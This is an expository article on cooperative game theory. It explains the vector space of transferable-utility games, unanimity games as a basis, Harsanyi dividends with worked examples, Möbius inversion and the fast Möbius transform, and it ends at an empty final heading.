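# Writing cooperative games as weighted sums of unanimity games: Harsanyi dividends and the vector space of games

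## What is a cooperative game, and how can games be added together?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of people, firms or states can achieve by working together, and how their members might divide the proceeds. A cooperative game is a function that assigns a number to every group that could form. For a given set of players, one can add these functions together and multiply them by numbers, as with lists of figures, so the games form a vector space. Every game in this space is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in which a group produces 1 if it contains every member of some chosen team and 0 otherwise. The weights are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. Game theorists use them to compute and compare rules for sharing joint gains, and to describe large games briefly.

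Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes three ways to describe a strategic situation. The most detailed is a tree that records who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. A coarser description keeps only the strategies open to each player. The cooperative description omits the strategies too and keeps only what each group of players could obtain. Its conclusions therefore do not depend on the fine details of a bargaining procedure, but it does not explain how a group reached its agreement.

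### Three people who can work alone or together

Suppose that player 1 restores furniture, player 2 upholsters chairs, and player 3 owns a van but has neither skill. Their weekly earnings are given in units of 100 euros. Alone, player 1 earns 4, player 2 earns 2 and player 3 earns nothing. Players 1 and 2 together earn 10, because they can sell finished chairs. Players 1 and 3 together earn 6, because the van lets player 1 reach buyers further away. Players 2 and 3 together earn 2, because player 2's customers all live nearby and the van makes no difference. All three together earn 11.

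The set of all players is N, here {1, 2, 3}. A coalition is any subset of N, including the single players, the empty set ∅ and the grand coalition N itself. The number that a coalition S can earn is its worth, v(S), and v(12) is shorthand for the worth of the coalition {1, 2}. The cooperative game is the whole function v, with one condition attached: v(∅) = 0. So the game here is

v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 10, v(13) = 6, v(23) = 2, v(123) = 11.

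In this game, groups never earn less by joining together, and the three players earn 11 together, more than they could earn in total by splitting up (the best split, with player 3 left out, gives 10). The definition doesn't require this, so a function that gives a group less than its members could earn separately is also a game. The function v doesn't determine how the players divide the 11. A payoff rule, which is a function that gives each player a payoff in every game, does that.

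Worths often come from a formula. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considers a market in which some traders own one right glove each, the others own one left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. A coalition's worth in dollars is the smaller of its two glove counts. Shapley reads v(S) as the amount that S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He points out that this amount is too pessimistic a measure of what S can expect if outsiders could hurt S only by hurting themselves badly. This problem does not arise in the furniture example, because nobody outside a coalition can affect its earnings.

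According to Shapley, assigning one number to each coalition also implies that players measure utility on a common scale and can transfer it freely to one another within the coalition. Under this assumption, called transferable utility, a coalition's worth is a single amount that its members can divide in any way. The three players could split their 11 as 6, 4 and 1, or give it all to player 2. The handbook chapter *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* distinguishes transferable utility, which is a condition on each player's preferences, from side payments, which the rules must allow. A permitted payment may still fail to transfer utility one for one if, for example, the tenth hundred euros means less to its recipient than the first. Without transferable utility, each coalition has a set of possible payoff combinations instead of a single number, and the simple addition described next no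 longer works in the same form.

### Adding two games and rescaling one

Let the same three people also run a market stall at weekends, with worths w(S). The sum of the two games is the game v + w in which each coalition's worth is the sum of its worths in the two:

(v + w)(S) = v(S) + w(S) for every coalition S.

Multiplying a game by a real number a multiplies every worth by a, so (av)(S) = a · v(S). The following example shows the operations with invented figures for the stall.

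| Coalition | Workshop, v | Stall, w | Sum, v + w | Average, ½v + ½w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 23 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 123 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 9 |

The sum describes two projects run side by side, and it is accurate only if neither affects the other. If a weekend at the stall left player 1 too tired to restore furniture on Monday, the true worths of the combined business would be lower than v + w. The sum also assumes that the same coalition works together on both projects, so it doesn't cover player 1 working with player 2 during the week and with player 3 on Saturday.

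Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, mentions another interpretation, which avoids the worry about interference. If a fair coin decides which of two games the players will face, the average of the two games naturally describes their situation before the toss. Its worths are the expected worths in the last column.

Multiplying a game by a positive number is like changing the currency. If v gives the workshop's earnings in euros and a euro buys 1.10 dollars, then 1.1v gives the same earnings in dollars. Multiplying by −1 turns each gain into an equal loss. The resulting game, −v, is mainly useful because it lets us subtract games, so that (v + w) − w = v.

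### From a list of worths to a point in space

Since v(∅) is always 0, the seven other worths determine a three-player game. In the order of the table, the workshop game is the list (4, 2, 0, 10, 6, 2, 11). To add two games or scale one, we add or scale their lists entry by entry.

A two-player game has three non-empty coalitions, so it is a point in three-dimensional space with coordinates v(1), v(2) and v(12). The workshop without player 3 is the point (4, 2, 10). A three-player game is a point in seven-dimensional real space in the same sense. It is described by seven numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and each can vary independently of the others.

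Each player is either in or out of a coalition, so n players can form 2^n coalitions. The worth of the empty coalition is fixed in advance, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to specify. That is 7 numbers for 3 players, 1,023 for 10, 1,048,575 for 20 and 1,073,741,823 for 30. At one coalition per second, assessing them all would take about 12 days for 20 players and 34 years for 30.

*Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (Kiang, 2026) considers the United Nations Security Council, whose 15 members give a space of games with 32,767 dimensions. If the five permanent members are interchangeable, and so are the ten elected members, a coalition's worth depends only on how many members of each kind it has. There are 6 × 11 = 66 combinations, one of which is the empty coalition, so 65 numbers are enough to specify the game. A general 15-player game lacks this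 symmetry and needs all 32,767 numbers.

### The vocabulary of linear algebra

A vector space is a collection of objects that can be added together and multiplied by real numbers without leaving the collection, and that obey the usual rules of arithmetic: the order of addition does not matter, there is a zero, every object has a negative, and so on. The games on a given player set form a vector space. The rules hold for games because they hold for the real numbers at each coalition, and the zero is the game in which every coalition is worth nothing. Sums and multiples of games still satisfy v(∅) = 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 and a · 0 = 0. If the condition were v(∅) = 1 instead, games would not form a vector space, because the sum of two games would give the empty coalition a value of 2.

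Some natural-looking classes of games fail the same test. For example, the games in which a larger coalition is never worth less than a smaller one inside it do not form a vector space, because the workshop game v is one of them but −v is not. Using linear algebra in full requires admitting every function with v(∅) = 0, including many that describe no sensible enterprise.

A linear combination of games is the result of multiplying each game by a number and adding the results, for example 2v − 3w. A set of games spans the space if every game in the space is a linear combination of games in the set. The set is linearly independent if no game in it is a linear combination of the others. The workshop game v, the stall game w and their sum v + w are not linearly independent, because the third is a linear combination of the first two. A basis is a linearly independent set of games that spans the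 space.

Given a basis, every game can be written as a weighted sum of basis games in exactly one way. If two different sets of weights gave the same game, subtracting one sum from the other would give the zero game as a weighted sum of basis games with at least one nonzero weight. The basis game with that weight could then be written as a weighted sum of the others, which contradicts the linear independence of the basis. The unique weights for a game are its coordinates in that basis.

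All bases of a vector space have the same number of members, called the dimension of the space. For n-player games, the dimension is 2^n − 1. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, states that any linearly independent set of 2^n − 1 games is therefore a basis, so there is no need to check separately that it spans the space. For three players, any seven linearly independent games form a basis.

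### The obvious basis and what it fails to show

One basis is available at once. For each non-empty coalition T, take the game e_T in which T is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. The workshop is then

v = 4e_1 + 2e_2 + 0e_3 + 10e_12 + 6e_13 + 2e_23 + 11e_123.

The equation holds at the coalition {1, 2} because every game on the right is 0 there except e_12, which contributes 10. The same reasoning works for the other six coalitions and for any other list of worths, so these games span the space. They are also linearly independent, because e_T gives T a worth of 1, while any combination of the others gives it 0.

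The coordinates in this basis are the worths themselves, so they take no work to find and give no new information. The 10 in front of e_12 combines the 6 that players 1 and 2 would have earned separately with the 4 that they gain by joining up. If the three players gained nothing from cooperating, every coalition would earn the sum of what its members earn alone, and the list would be (4, 2, 0, 6, 4, 2, 6). Six of these seven coordinates are not zero, and a reader has to add up the individual worths to see that there is no gain from cooperation.

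The building blocks also resemble almost no real partnerships. In e_12, players 1 and 2 produce 1 together, but the group produces nothing if player 3 joins. It also takes four of these games to express the simple fact that player 1 adds 4 to any group. Unsurprisingly, game theorists usually work in a different basis, as *Shapley Meets Tutte* (2026) notes.

### Coordinates without distances

Coordinates let us solve equations about games, count dimensions and test for independence. To measure how far apart two games are, or to tell whether they are perpendicular, we also need an inner product, which is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, as the dot product does for arrows. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, and two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. The definition of a vector space does not include an inner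 product, and one space can have many, according to *Definition and Properties of an Inner Product*, in The Geometry of Mathematical Methods.

The first candidate is to multiply two games' worths for each coalition and add the products. This gives a difference of 1 in the worth of player 3 alone the same weight as a difference of 1 in the worth of the grand coalition. With 20 players, there are 184,756 coalitions of ten and only one of twenty, so mid-sized coalitions would dominate every comparison. Equal weighting may be right for some purpose, but the idea of a game gives no reason to choose it.

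Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, defines the inner product of two games by multiplying their Harsanyi dividends, instead of their worths, coalition by coalition and adding the results. This choice can change which of two games is longer. With three players, let e_1 be the game in which player 1 alone is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Its length is 1 by worths and 2 by dividends, while the game in which every coalition containing player 1 is worth 1, and the rest 0, has length 2 by worths and 1 by dividends. The choice also changes angles. If e_2 is the same game as e_1 but for player 2, the two are perpendicular by worths and at 60 degrees by dividends. Feys calls the dividend version canonical and proves that the geometry of payoff rules built on it is the same for any basis whose members are perpendicular and of length 1. The theorem is correct,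 but it does not remove the original choice, because it measures angles and lengths with Feys's own inner product, which is defined by declaring the unanimity games perpendicular and of length 1.

This choice can change the players' payoffs. A game is additive if each coalition's worth is the sum of its members' separate worths. Such a game is described by one number per player, which can be read as that player's payoff. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) studies payoff rules that pick the additive game nearest to v, where the distance is a weighted sum of squared differences in worth. For the workshop, if the payoffs must add up to 11 and all coalitions have equal weight, the nearest additive game gives payoffs of about 6.67, 3.67 and 0.67. If the weight on one-person coalitions is tripled, the payoffs become about 6.17, 3.67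 and 1.17, so player 1 loses 50 euros a week to player 3.

Tanino, in *One-Point Solutions Obtained from Best Approximation Problems for Cooperative Games*, credits Kultti and Salonen with the general result behind this. If a payoff rule respects addition and scaling, shares out exactly v(N), and leaves additive games unchanged, then some inner product makes it the "nearest additive game" rule. Closeness is therefore a reason to prefer one such rule to another only if there is an independent argument for the distance used.

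## Why can every game be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games?

A unanimity game, unlike the games e_T, describes an ordinary kind of team, whose output stays the same when other people join. For each non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has the worths

u_T(S) = 1 if S contains every member of T, and u_T(S) = 0 otherwise.

A bank account that requires the signatures of both player 1 and player 2 is an example of u_12. Those two can release the money, and so can all three players together, but player 1 cannot do it alone or with player 3. If T has only one member, that player needs nobody's help. The game 4u_1 gives 4 to every coalition that includes player 1, so we need only one term to write it, instead of the four we needed with the games e_T.

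Three players have seven unanimity games. Each row of this table lists the worths of one of them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u_3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u_12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u_13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u_23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u_123 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

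The column for a coalition S has a 1 for every coalition T inside S. The column for {1, 3}, for instance, has ones in the rows u_1, u_3 and u_13. If we multiply each u_T by a weight d(T) and add up the results, the worth of S is therefore the total weight of the coalitions inside it:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} d(T).

Here Σ means "the sum of", and T ⊆ S means that every member of T is in S, so T can equal S. The empty coalition has weight 0. Nearly every argument below is based on this equation.

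Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper with the central theorem that, for any set of players, the unanimity games form a basis of the space of games. Every game therefore has exactly one list of weights d(T). Shapley needed this to prove that only one payoff rule satisfies a short list of conditions. In papers of 1959 and 1963, John Harsanyi interpreted the weight d(T) as a dividend that the coalition T pays to its members, and the weights are still called dividends. Faigle and Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and Linear Transforms of Cooperation Systems*, credit Harsanyi with showing that the weights exist, but Shapley's earlier theorem already implies this.

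### Two proofs that the unanimity games form a basis

The number of unanimity games, 2^n − 1, equals the dimension of the space of games, so they form a basis if they are linearly independent. If they were dependent, some weighted sum of them with at least one nonzero weight would equal the zero game. Both proofs rule out such a sum.

The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a weighted sum of unanimity games equals the zero game and some of its weights are not zero. Among the coalitions with nonzero weight, choose a minimal one, T₀, meaning that no smaller coalition inside T₀ has nonzero weight. By the summation equation, the worth of T₀ is the total weight of the coalitions inside it, including T₀ itself. All of these weights are zero except the weight of T₀, so the worth of T₀ is not zero. This contradicts the assumption that the sum is the zero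 game, in which every coalition is worth zero.

The theorem would fail if unanimity games with nonzero weights could sum to the zero game. The sum 3u_12 − u_13 − 2u_123 shows why they cannot. It gives the grand coalition a worth of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 and every single player 0, but it gives {1, 2} a worth of 3. The weights on u_13 and u_123 cannot cancel this 3, since both games give 0 to any coalition without player 3. Both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are minimal here, meaning that no smaller coalition inside them has a nonzero weight, and the proof could use either. A minimal coalition need not be the smallest one: a coalition of five can be minimal while a coalition of two that it does not contain also has a nonzero weight.

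The other proof uses the shape of the table. Every diagonal entry is 1, because every coalition contains itself. Every entry below the diagonal shows whether a coalition S contains a different coalition T that comes later in the list. The coalitions are listed by size, so S has no more members than T and cannot contain it, which makes the entry 0.

Suppose again that a weighted sum of the rows is zero in every column. The column for player 1 has only one nonzero entry, in the row u_1, so the weight of u_1 must be 0. The same is true of u_2 and u_3. The column for {1, 2} has nonzero entries only in the rows u_1, u_2 and u_12, and the first two have weight 0, so the weight of u_12 must be 0 too. Continuing to the right, we find that all seven weights are 0. The same argument works for n players. As a matrix, the table is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries,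 which is 1.

Listing coalitions by size is convenient, but any order works if each coalition comes after all the smaller coalitions inside it. For example, a computer can number the coalitions in binary, with one digit for each player. Player 1 adds 1 to the number, player 2 adds 2 and player 3 adds 4, so the coalition {1, 3} has the number 5. Removing a player lowers the number, so counting upwards from 1 gives a suitable order.

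Faigle and Grabisch state the triangular argument more generally. Other numbers can replace the ones, provided that no diagonal entry is zero and that an entry is zero whenever the row's coalition is not inside the column's. For example, if each team T produced 1 by itself and 5 with any outsider present, the resulting games would also form a basis. The games e_T, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, form a basis too.

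Because the diagonal entries are all 1, finding the weights never involves a division, so a game whose worths are whole numbers has whole-number dividends. If the diagonal entries were 2, some of these games would need fractional weights.

### Finding the dividends from the smallest coalitions up

Both proofs show that the weights exist, and the triangular one also suggests how to find them. In the summation equation for a coalition T, one of the terms on the right is d(T) and all the others belong to smaller coalitions. If we already know the others, we can solve for d(T). This gives the recursion that Dehez uses to define the dividends:

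d(T) = v(T) − the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside T.

A single player's dividend is that player's worth, since there is nothing to subtract. For the workshop, the steps are as follows.

| Coalition | Worth | Subtract | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | nothing | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | nothing | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 + 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 6 | 4 + 0 | 2 |
| 23 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 |
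| 123 | 11 | 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 2 + 0 | −1 |

The workshop game is therefore

v = 4u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_12 + 2u_13 − u_123.

The seven dividends add up to the worth of the grand coalition, 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 11. Similarly, the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 3 is the sum of their individual dividends and the dividend of the pair, 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The dividend of −1 means that the three players together earn 1 less than the sum of the dividends of the single players and pairs.

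The recursion also proves the theorem. At each step, exactly one value of d(T) satisfies the equation for T, so the weights exist and are unique. Later steps do not change d(T), because T's worth does not depend on the dividends of coalitions with members outside T.

For the same reason, adding players does not change the dividends of the old coalitions. The three coalitions formed from players 1 and 2 had dividends of 4, 2 and 4 before player 3 arrived with the van, and have the same dividends afterwards.

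The weekend stall's worths were 1, 1 and 3 for the single players, 2, 4 and 6 for the pairs, and 7 for all three. The recursion gives a simpler description, w = u_1 + u_2 + 3u_3 + 2u_23. Apart from what each person earns alone, the only gain comes from players 2 and 3 working together.

We can find the dividends of the two businesses combined by adding the dividends of v and w, without going back to the worths. The result is 5, 3 and 3 for the single players, 4, 2 and 2 for the pairs, and −1 for all three. The recursion for v + w must give the same dividends, because adding the two weighted sums gives a weighted sum for v + w, and each game has only one. Similarly, doubling all the worths in a game doubles all its dividends.

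### A formula that goes straight to one dividend

The recursion has to work through all the smaller coalitions before it reaches T. We can avoid this by substituting the earlier results into the later ones. For a pair,

d(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2).

For three players, we subtract the dividends of the pairs and single players from v(123) and replace each dividend by its expression in worths. Each single player's worth then appears once with a minus sign, from that player's own dividend, and twice with a plus sign, from the two pairs that include the player. The net result is

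d(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

For the workshop this is 11 − 10 − 6 − 2 + 4 + 2 + 0 = −1, as before. Writing |T| for the number of members of T, the general formula is

d(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S).

The worth of T has a plus sign, the worths of its subcoalitions with one member fewer have a minus sign, those with two fewer have a plus sign, and so on.

To prove the formula, start with the right-hand side and use the summation equation to replace every v(S) by the sum of the dividends d(R) over the coalitions R inside S:

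Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T|−|S|) Σ_{R ⊆ S} d(R).

This double sum goes through each S in turn and adds up the dividends inside it. We can add the same terms in a different order, by taking each R in turn and collecting the signs of all the coalitions S that lie between R and T:

Σ_{R ⊆ T} d(R) · [ Σ_{R ⊆ S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T|−|S|) ].

The number in square brackets is how often d(R) appears in the total, counting appearances with a minus sign as negative. Let k be the number of players who are in T but not in R. A coalition S between R and T consists of R and some of these k players. If S leaves out j of them, its sign is (−1)^j, and the number of ways to choose which j to leave out is the binomial coefficient C(k, j). The bracket is therefore

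C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … ± C(k, k) = (1 − 1)^k,

by the binomial theorem. If k is at least 1, this is 0, so every smaller coalition's dividend cancels. If k = 0, then R = T, the only possible S is T itself, and the bracket is 1. What remains is d(T), which proves the formula.

For example, if R = {1} and T = {1, 2, 3}, the coalitions within T that contain R are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1}. Their signs are +, −, − and +, so player 1's dividend of 4 cancels out of the formula for d(123).

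The cancellation also follows from pairing up coalitions, without binomial coefficients. Let i be a player in T but not in R. Each S between R and T that leaves i out pairs with S ∪ {i}. The two coalitions differ in size by one, so their contributions have opposite signs and cancel.

If we define the numbers d(T) by the formula, add them up over all coalitions T inside S, and swap the sums, the same cancellation leaves only v(S). This proves, without using the dimension of the space, that the unanimity games span it.

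The formula also connects the two bases. In the game e_1, the only nonzero worth is v(1) = 1, so each dividend is just the sign in front of v(1), or 0 if v(1) does not appear. Hence

e_1 = u_1 − u_12 − u_13 + u_123.

Under Feys's inner product, which uses dividends, e_1 has length 2 because its four nonzero weights each have absolute value 1, so their squares sum to 4.

Errors in the worths can accumulate in a dividend, because subtracting a worth does not remove its error. The formula for a coalition of t players adds and subtracts 2^t − 1 worths. If each worth could be wrong by up to 0.5, the dividend of a three-player coalition could be wrong by up to 3.5, and that of a 20-player coalition by more than 500,000. These are the worst cases, in which every error pushes the result the same way. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the dividend's standard deviation is only √(2^t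 − 1) times that of a single worth, but for 20 players this is still about 1,024 times. Dividends of large coalitions are therefore hard to estimate from rough figures, even when those figures are accurate enough for most purposes.

### Why this is inclusion-exclusion

The principle of inclusion-exclusion counts the things that belong to at least one of several overlapping groups. Adding the sizes of the groups counts anything in two groups twice, so one subtracts the size of each overlap between two groups. One then adds back the size of each overlap among three groups, and so on.

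Suppose three workers receive 20 jobs, each of which needs a particular set of workers. Let v(S) be the number of jobs that coalition S can do. A job that needs the set T adds 1 to v(S) for every S containing T, so it adds the game u_T to v. The dividend d(T) is therefore the number of jobs that need exactly the members of T.

Suppose that, of the 20 jobs, players 1 and 2 can do 9 together, players 1 and 3 can do 6, and players 2 and 3 can do 6. To count the jobs that need all three players, we start by subtracting these numbers from 20. This gives −1, which is too low because each job that one player can do alone has been subtracted twice. For example, a job that player 1 can do alone is counted both for players 1 and 2 and for players 1 and 3. If players 1, 2 and 3 can do 3, 2 and 1 jobs alone, respectively, we add these back and get 20 − 21 + 6 = 5.

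This is the formula for d(123) again. The coalition {1, 2} can do exactly the jobs that do not need player 3, so there are v(12) of them. Similarly, v(1) jobs need neither player 2 nor player 3, and v(∅) = 0 jobs need nobody. Removing from the total every job for which at least one member of T is not needed leaves the jobs that need all of T.

In the workshop, d(123) is −1, which cannot be a number of jobs. The calculation is still valid because the proof of the formula only adds, subtracts and cancels, which also works for negative numbers and fractions. The jobs are best thought of as an aid to memory, since they don't fit every game.

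### Möbius inversion

The problem solved above, recovering a set of numbers from their totals, also occurs where there are no coalitions. If a shop's takings since Monday morning amount to 300 euros by Monday evening, 800 by Tuesday evening and 1,000 by Wednesday evening, the daily takings were 300, 500 and 200. Each total is the sum of the daily takings so far, just as a coalition's worth is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions contained in it, including itself. Subtracting the previous total gives each day's takings, but dividends need a longer formula because a coalition can have several others directly below it, as {1, 2, 3} has {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

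Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, treats all such problems together. The setting is a partially ordered set, a collection in which some elements come below others, but two elements need not be comparable. Coalitions are an example: {1} is below {1, 2}, while neither of {1, 2} and {1, 3} is below the other. Suppose that g(x) is the sum of f(y) over all elements y that are below x or equal to it. Under mild conditions that every finite collection satisfies, Rota shows how to recover f:

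f(x) = Σ_{y ≤ x} g(y) μ(y, x).

The numbers μ(y, x) are the values of the Möbius function, which depends only on the order. The article on *Möbius inversion* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines them by two rules. First, μ(x, x) = 1. Second, if x is below y, then the values μ(x, z) for all z from x up to y, including both ends, add to 0.

These rules give us the signs for coalitions. Start at a coalition S, where the value is 1. If we add one player, the two values must add up to 0, so the new one is −1. If we add two players, there are four coalitions. The first three have values 1, −1 and −1, so the last must have the value 1. If we add three players, the earlier values are one 1, three −1s and three 1s, which add up to 1, so the last value is −1. The pattern is (−1)^(|T|−|S|), which matches the signs in the formula for the dividends.

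In matrix terms, the Möbius function gives the entries of the inverse of the table of ones and zeros. For three players, the inverse has zeros in the same places as the table, and some of the ones become −1. Its last column is 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, which are the signs of the worths in the formula for d(123). In Faigle and Grabisch's notation, multiplying the list of dividends by the table gives the worths, and multiplying the list of worths by the inverse gives the dividends.

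The function is named after August Ferdinand Möbius, whose 1832 inversion formula, according to Rota, concerned whole numbers ordered by divisibility. Divisibility sometimes orders numbers exactly as inclusion orders coalitions. For example, the divisors of 30 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, and each is the product of a subset of the primes 2, 3 and 5. One divisor divides another exactly when its subset is contained in the other's, so these eight numbers have the same order as the eight coalitions of three players. Replacing each number with the corresponding coalition turns a formula about divisors of 30 into a formula about three-player games.

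Rota credits Weisner with the first coherent version of the general formula, Philip Hall with rediscovering it soon afterwards, and Ward with stating it in full generality, but observes that none of them developed its implications for counting problems. His own paper did this systematically. It appeared eleven years after Shapley's theorem, so game theorists did not need the general theory to obtain the dividends. The theory is useful to them because it shows which parts of the argument depend on coalitions being arbitrary subsets and which would work for any order.

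### A faster calculation, one player at a time

Rota gets the signs for subsets by treating each player separately. Choosing a coalition means choosing "out" or "in" for each of the n players. For one player, the Möbius function is −1 from "out" to "in" and 1 from either state to itself. When an order is built from separate choices like these, its Möbius function is the product of the functions for the individual choices, so each player who is in T but not in S contributes a factor of −1. Because the sign splits into one factor per player, there is also a faster method that deals with the players in turn instead of all at once.

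To compute the dividends, we start with the list of worths. From the entry of each coalition that contains player 1, we subtract the entry of the same coalition without player 1. We then do the same for player 2, using the updated list, and so on for the other players. After the last player, the list contains the dividends. Here is the calculation for the workshop.

| Coalition | Worth | After player 1 | After player 2 | After player 3 |
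|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 123 | 11 | 9 | 3 | −1 |

In the bottom row, the first step subtracts the 2 for {2, 3} from 11, the second subtracts the 6 for {1, 3} from 9, and the third subtracts the 4 for {1, 2} from 3. The second and third steps must use the figures in the column just completed, not the original worths. By the third step, for example, the entry for {1, 2} has fallen from 10 to 4.

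Each intermediate figure is a sum of dividends. The worth 11 is the sum of all seven. The entry for {2, 3} is the sum of those that do not involve player 1, so subtracting it leaves the dividends of coalitions containing player 1, which add up to 4 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 9. After the step for player 2, only the dividends of coalitions containing both players 1 and 2 remain, and they add up to 4 − 1 = 3. After the step for player 3, only the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is left. In every row, the step for a player in the row's coalition removes the dividends of coalitions that lack that player, so only the coalition's own dividend remains at the end. The order of the players does not affect the result.

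This method is the fast Möbius transform. The documentation of tucoopy, a Python package for cooperative games, describes an implementation that works "in place", overwriting the list of worths instead of making a new list at each step. Overwriting is safe because the step for player i changes only the entries of coalitions that contain i, and subtracts only entries of coalitions that do not. Going through the players again and adding instead of subtracting recovers the worths from the dividends.

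Each player belongs to half of all coalitions, or 2^(n−1) of them, so n players require n · 2^(n−1) subtractions. Three players require 12, including three that subtract the empty coalition's 0 from a single player's entry.

The direct formula needs one step for every pair of coalitions S and T with S inside T. Each player can be in both coalitions, in T only, or in neither, so there are 3^n such pairs. The recursion also needs roughly 3^n steps, because it subtracts every smaller dividend separately.

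| Players | Direct formula, 3^n | One player at a time, n · 2^(n−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 12 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 10,485,760 |
| 30 | about 206 trillion | about 16 billion |

At a billion steps per second, the direct formula would take about 3.5 seconds for 20 players and more than two days for 30. The fast method would take about a hundredth of a second for 20 players and 16 seconds for 30. But the direct formula may be better if we want only one dividend, since the dividend of a five-player coalition requires adding and subtracting only 31 worths, no matter how many other players there are.

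The fast method takes fewer arithmetic steps, but it still needs every worth. Any method that finds all the dividends of an arbitrary game does, because changing v(T) alone changes d(T) by the same amount.

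## What does a Harsanyi dividend measure?

The word "dividend" comes from a theory of bargaining that John Harsanyi published in 1959 and reworked in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). John Nash had already proposed a solution for two people. If utility is transferable and each person works alone if talks fail, Nash's solution gives each of them their solo earnings plus half of the gain from cooperating. Players 1 and 2 of the workshop earn 10 together and a total of 6 separately, so each would get 2 more than they earn alone.

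The gain is harder to identify when there is a third player. Player 1 can work with player 2, with player 3 or with both. What player 1 should accept in a three-way deal depends on the deals available to each pair, and each pair would have to bargain over its own deal too. Harsanyi's model treats all these negotiations together.

According to *The grand dividends value* (Besner, 2022), Harsanyi assumed that each player belongs simultaneously to every coalition that can be formed with that player. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the theory of cooperative games, had assumed that each player belongs to only one. In Harsanyi's model, each coalition acts as a syndicate that guarantees its members a payment, called a dividend. A player's final payoff is the sum of the dividends received from all of these syndicates.

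In the workshop, player 1 belongs to four syndicates, with dividends of 4 for player 1 alone, 4 for players 1 and 2, 2 for players 1 and 3, and −1 for all three. If each syndicate divides its dividend equally, player 1 receives 4 + 2 + 1 − 1/3, or about 6.67. The syndicate of all three takes money from its members because the other syndicates pay out 12 in total, but the three players earn only 11. The dividends of the syndicates inside any coalition add up to its worth, so, as Dehez notes, every coalition can afford to pay them.

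Harsanyi's model also covers players who cannot transfer utility. In that case, according to *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca, 2018), the members of each coalition negotiate a list of dividends, and the procedure is hard to work with. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) gives a compact definition that assigns each coalition a single number, which every member receives after their utilities are suitably rescaled. With transferable utility, players 1 and 2 each receive 2 from their coalition, half of the pair's total dividend d(12) = 4.

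### What a group adds beyond its smaller groups

Recent papers often explain the dividend without mentioning bargaining. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) describes it as what a group adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) contrasts a coalition's cumulative worth v(T) with its incremental worth d(T).

A group can earn a lot and still have a dividend of zero. In *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), the players are highway segments and the worths are toll revenues. In one example, three segments together bring in 90, all of it from routes that need only two segments. Two of the pairs have dividends of 60 and 30, which account for the full 90, so the dividend of all three together is zero.

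For two players, the dividend is what they earn together minus the sum of what each earns alone. It is positive if they are complements, like the furniture restorer and the upholsterer, and negative if they are substitutes, like two ice-cream sellers who take each other's customers on one small beach.

For three players, the dividend shows how the third changes the gain that the other two make from each other. Without the van, players 1 and 2 gain 4 by working together. With player 3 present throughout, the corresponding gain is

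v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 11 − 6 − 2 + 0 = 3.

The gain has fallen by 1, so d(123) = −1. We get the same answer whichever player we treat as the third. For example, players 1 and 3 gain 2 from each other without player 2, but only 1 with player 2 present. The gain might fall because player 1 cannot spend the same hour finishing chairs with player 2 and driving to distant buyers with player 3.

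### A Venn diagram with negative areas

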